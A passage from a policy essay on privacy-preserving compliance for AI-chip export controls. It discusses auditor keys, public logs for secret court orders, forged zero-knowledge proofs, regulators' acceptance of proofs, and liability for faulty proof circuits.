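Confidential payment systems already give auditors access, mostly through single keys. A Zcash user can hand over a viewing key, which shows the payments of one account but does not let the auditor spend its coins. This suits a company that wants to satisfy its own accountant, but it would not help an investigator of C if C refused to hand over the key.

In Solana's design for confidential transfers, the creator of a token can name an auditor, whose key decrypts the amount of every transfer. The auditor can do this at any time, without the user's cooperation and without leaving a trace. If the same design were used for customer files, the auditor would effectively be their custodian.

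A public log can show how often officials open files. Frankle and colleagues designed one for secret US court orders that let the police obtain people's data from technology companies. They were concerned that judges often forget to unseal old orders and that officials could forge orders. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

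In this design, a judge who signs a secret order posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which its secrecy ends. The police post a commitment to their request and a proof that it matches the order. If linking the request to a specific order would reveal too much, the police can prove only that it matches some order from the past month. The company posts a commitment and a proof for the data it hands over. Judges can also use secure multiparty computation (MPC) to publish totals. Each judge splits their figures among the servers of 12 appeals courts.

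The commitments let the public see when a court decides not to release an order after all, as MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* points out.

The key holders could use such a log by answering only requests that the bureau had already committed to in public. After the investigation, C would learn that the bureau had read its papers and why. Because the commitment is public before the key holders answer, even an anonymous entry might warn a customer with something to hide if the provider has only four customers. One log for all providers would reduce this risk.

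Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that police and a company could collude and post nothing to the log. They rely on judges to ask for the log entries when the data are used as evidence. This safeguard would be weaker for export controls, because the bureau can put a company on the Entity List without going to court.

### When the list or the rule changes

Checking current customers against a new list is easy when the provider knows where their parents are based. If C's parent were in Dublin and the bureau added Ireland to the country list, the provider could recalculate its total the same day and get 19.3 million TPP. But if C had used a credential to hide its parent, the provider would have to ask C for a new proof. The bureau should set a deadline after which providers count customers that haven't responded as coming from a listed country.

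When the bureau discovers a front company, it may also ask whether that company ever rented chips, even if the rental was lawful at the time. A provider that has kept its old tables can prove that the name is absent from each of them.

Old tables don't help if the new rule depends on a fact that nobody recorded. If the bureau began to count every company in which investors from listed countries own 25%, a table that contains only the parent's country would not show which companies to count. A custodian might find the shareholdings in its files.

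Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, warn that limited disclosure can prevent unplanned discoveries and make mistakes harder to find. These proofs also fix data and procedures in advance, which they call "stickiness". This prevents tampering but makes early mistakes harder to correct, so they suggest building in alerts and opportunities to revisit the original choices. A provider could prepare for new rules by committing to more facts than the current rule requires, such as every shareholder above 10%. The extra facts would stay hidden until a new rule required them.

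### After a forged proof

When the bureau first accepts proofs, it should reserve the right to demand new proofs about old roots, so that it can recheck old reports after a forgery. Five years of storage may be too short. If a flaw stayed hidden for six years, a provider might already have lawfully destroyed the tables of customers who left in the first year.

A forged proof affects others who relied on it. US export rules forbid companies to service or otherwise deal in goods they know were exported unlawfully, so the chip exporter may have to stop supporting the chips. An honest provider that finds an error in its own proofs can report it voluntarily, which usually reduces the penalty. It then has to keep the related records until the bureau allows it to destroy them.

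### Proofs instead of records

Regulators show little sign of accepting zero-knowledge proofs in place of records. Least Authority's *Balancing Privacy-Enhancing Technologies and Legal Disclosure Obligations* reports that mainstream regulators have not formally recognised zero-knowledge credentials as sufficient on their own, and that authorities still want human-readable evidence. The firm audits cryptographic software, so it has no obvious reason to understate demand for cryptographic proofs. It suggests depositing disclosure keys with a third party where the law requires access. Threshold opening would provide the same access with less trust in any one holder.

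The EU's age checks come closest to an exception, but they only have to establish that a visitor is old enough, while export law requires companies to keep the actual documents. A bureau could still accept proofs for routine reporting and leave the files with the provider.

Bamberger and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for tax audits. A review board would publicly decide how to certify the secret program that selects taxpayers, and each audit would come with a proof that a certified program selected the taxpayer. They also say regulators should ask whether secrecy has real value in each case, what chance discoveries secrecy would prevent, and who should pay for the proofs. In the data-centre example, the provider should probably pay, because it holds the secrets and the proofs for the sum cost little.

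### Who is liable when the code is wrong

A regulator has to define what it approved before anyone can assign blame. Bamberger and colleagues discuss a DNA analysis program that New York City's medical examiner used in criminal cases. The regulator had approved the program without specifying whether a bug fix would require new approval, so unidentified employees apparently decided which changes mattered.

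With a proof system, the regulator must choose between approving one exact file and approving a more general description. An examiner of D's software would face the same dilemma.

Civil penalties under US export law do not usually require intent, but Morrison Foerster points out that the new licence requirement applies only if a company has "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. A provider would therefore have a good defence if it entered true figures into an approved circuit with a hidden flaw, until it learned the real total, but no defence if it entered false figures.

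The code's author will often escape liability, because open-source software is usually licensed "as is". A new EU directive treats software as a product, but it lets only individuals claim compensation, not companies that lose business. The bureau could hire the author under a contract that makes the author pay for certain errors, but the author would charge more.

Issuers may also face less liability than those who rely on them would like. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly certified a balance sheet were not liable for negligence to a lender that had no contract with them. The chip exporter would be in a similar position to the lender if it relied on an issuer's careless statement about C's parent. The bureau could require issuers to accept liability and carry insurance before adding them to its approved list.

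A provider that relied on the bureau's approval of a faulty circuit would have difficulty bringing a claim against the bureau itself. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by home buyers who had relied on a careless federal appraisal, because the government has kept its immunity from misrepresentation claims. That immunity would probably apply to the provider's claim too.

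If none of these parties pays, the customer bears the loss. In an extreme example, Britain's Post Office scandal, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system with serious faults. English law presumed that computers worked properly, and the accused could not inspect the system to show otherwise. F would have the same difficulty if a court treated a valid proof as conclusive evidence that the refusal was right.

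It would be reasonable to make each party liable for what it controls. The provider would be liable for its figures and for keeping the tables, the issuer for its signature, and the bureau for the circuit it approved. The bureau would also have to waive some of its immunity, or at least promise not to punish providers for the bureau's errors. F might still get no compensation for lost business, so it would need a quick review by someone who could reverse the refusal.
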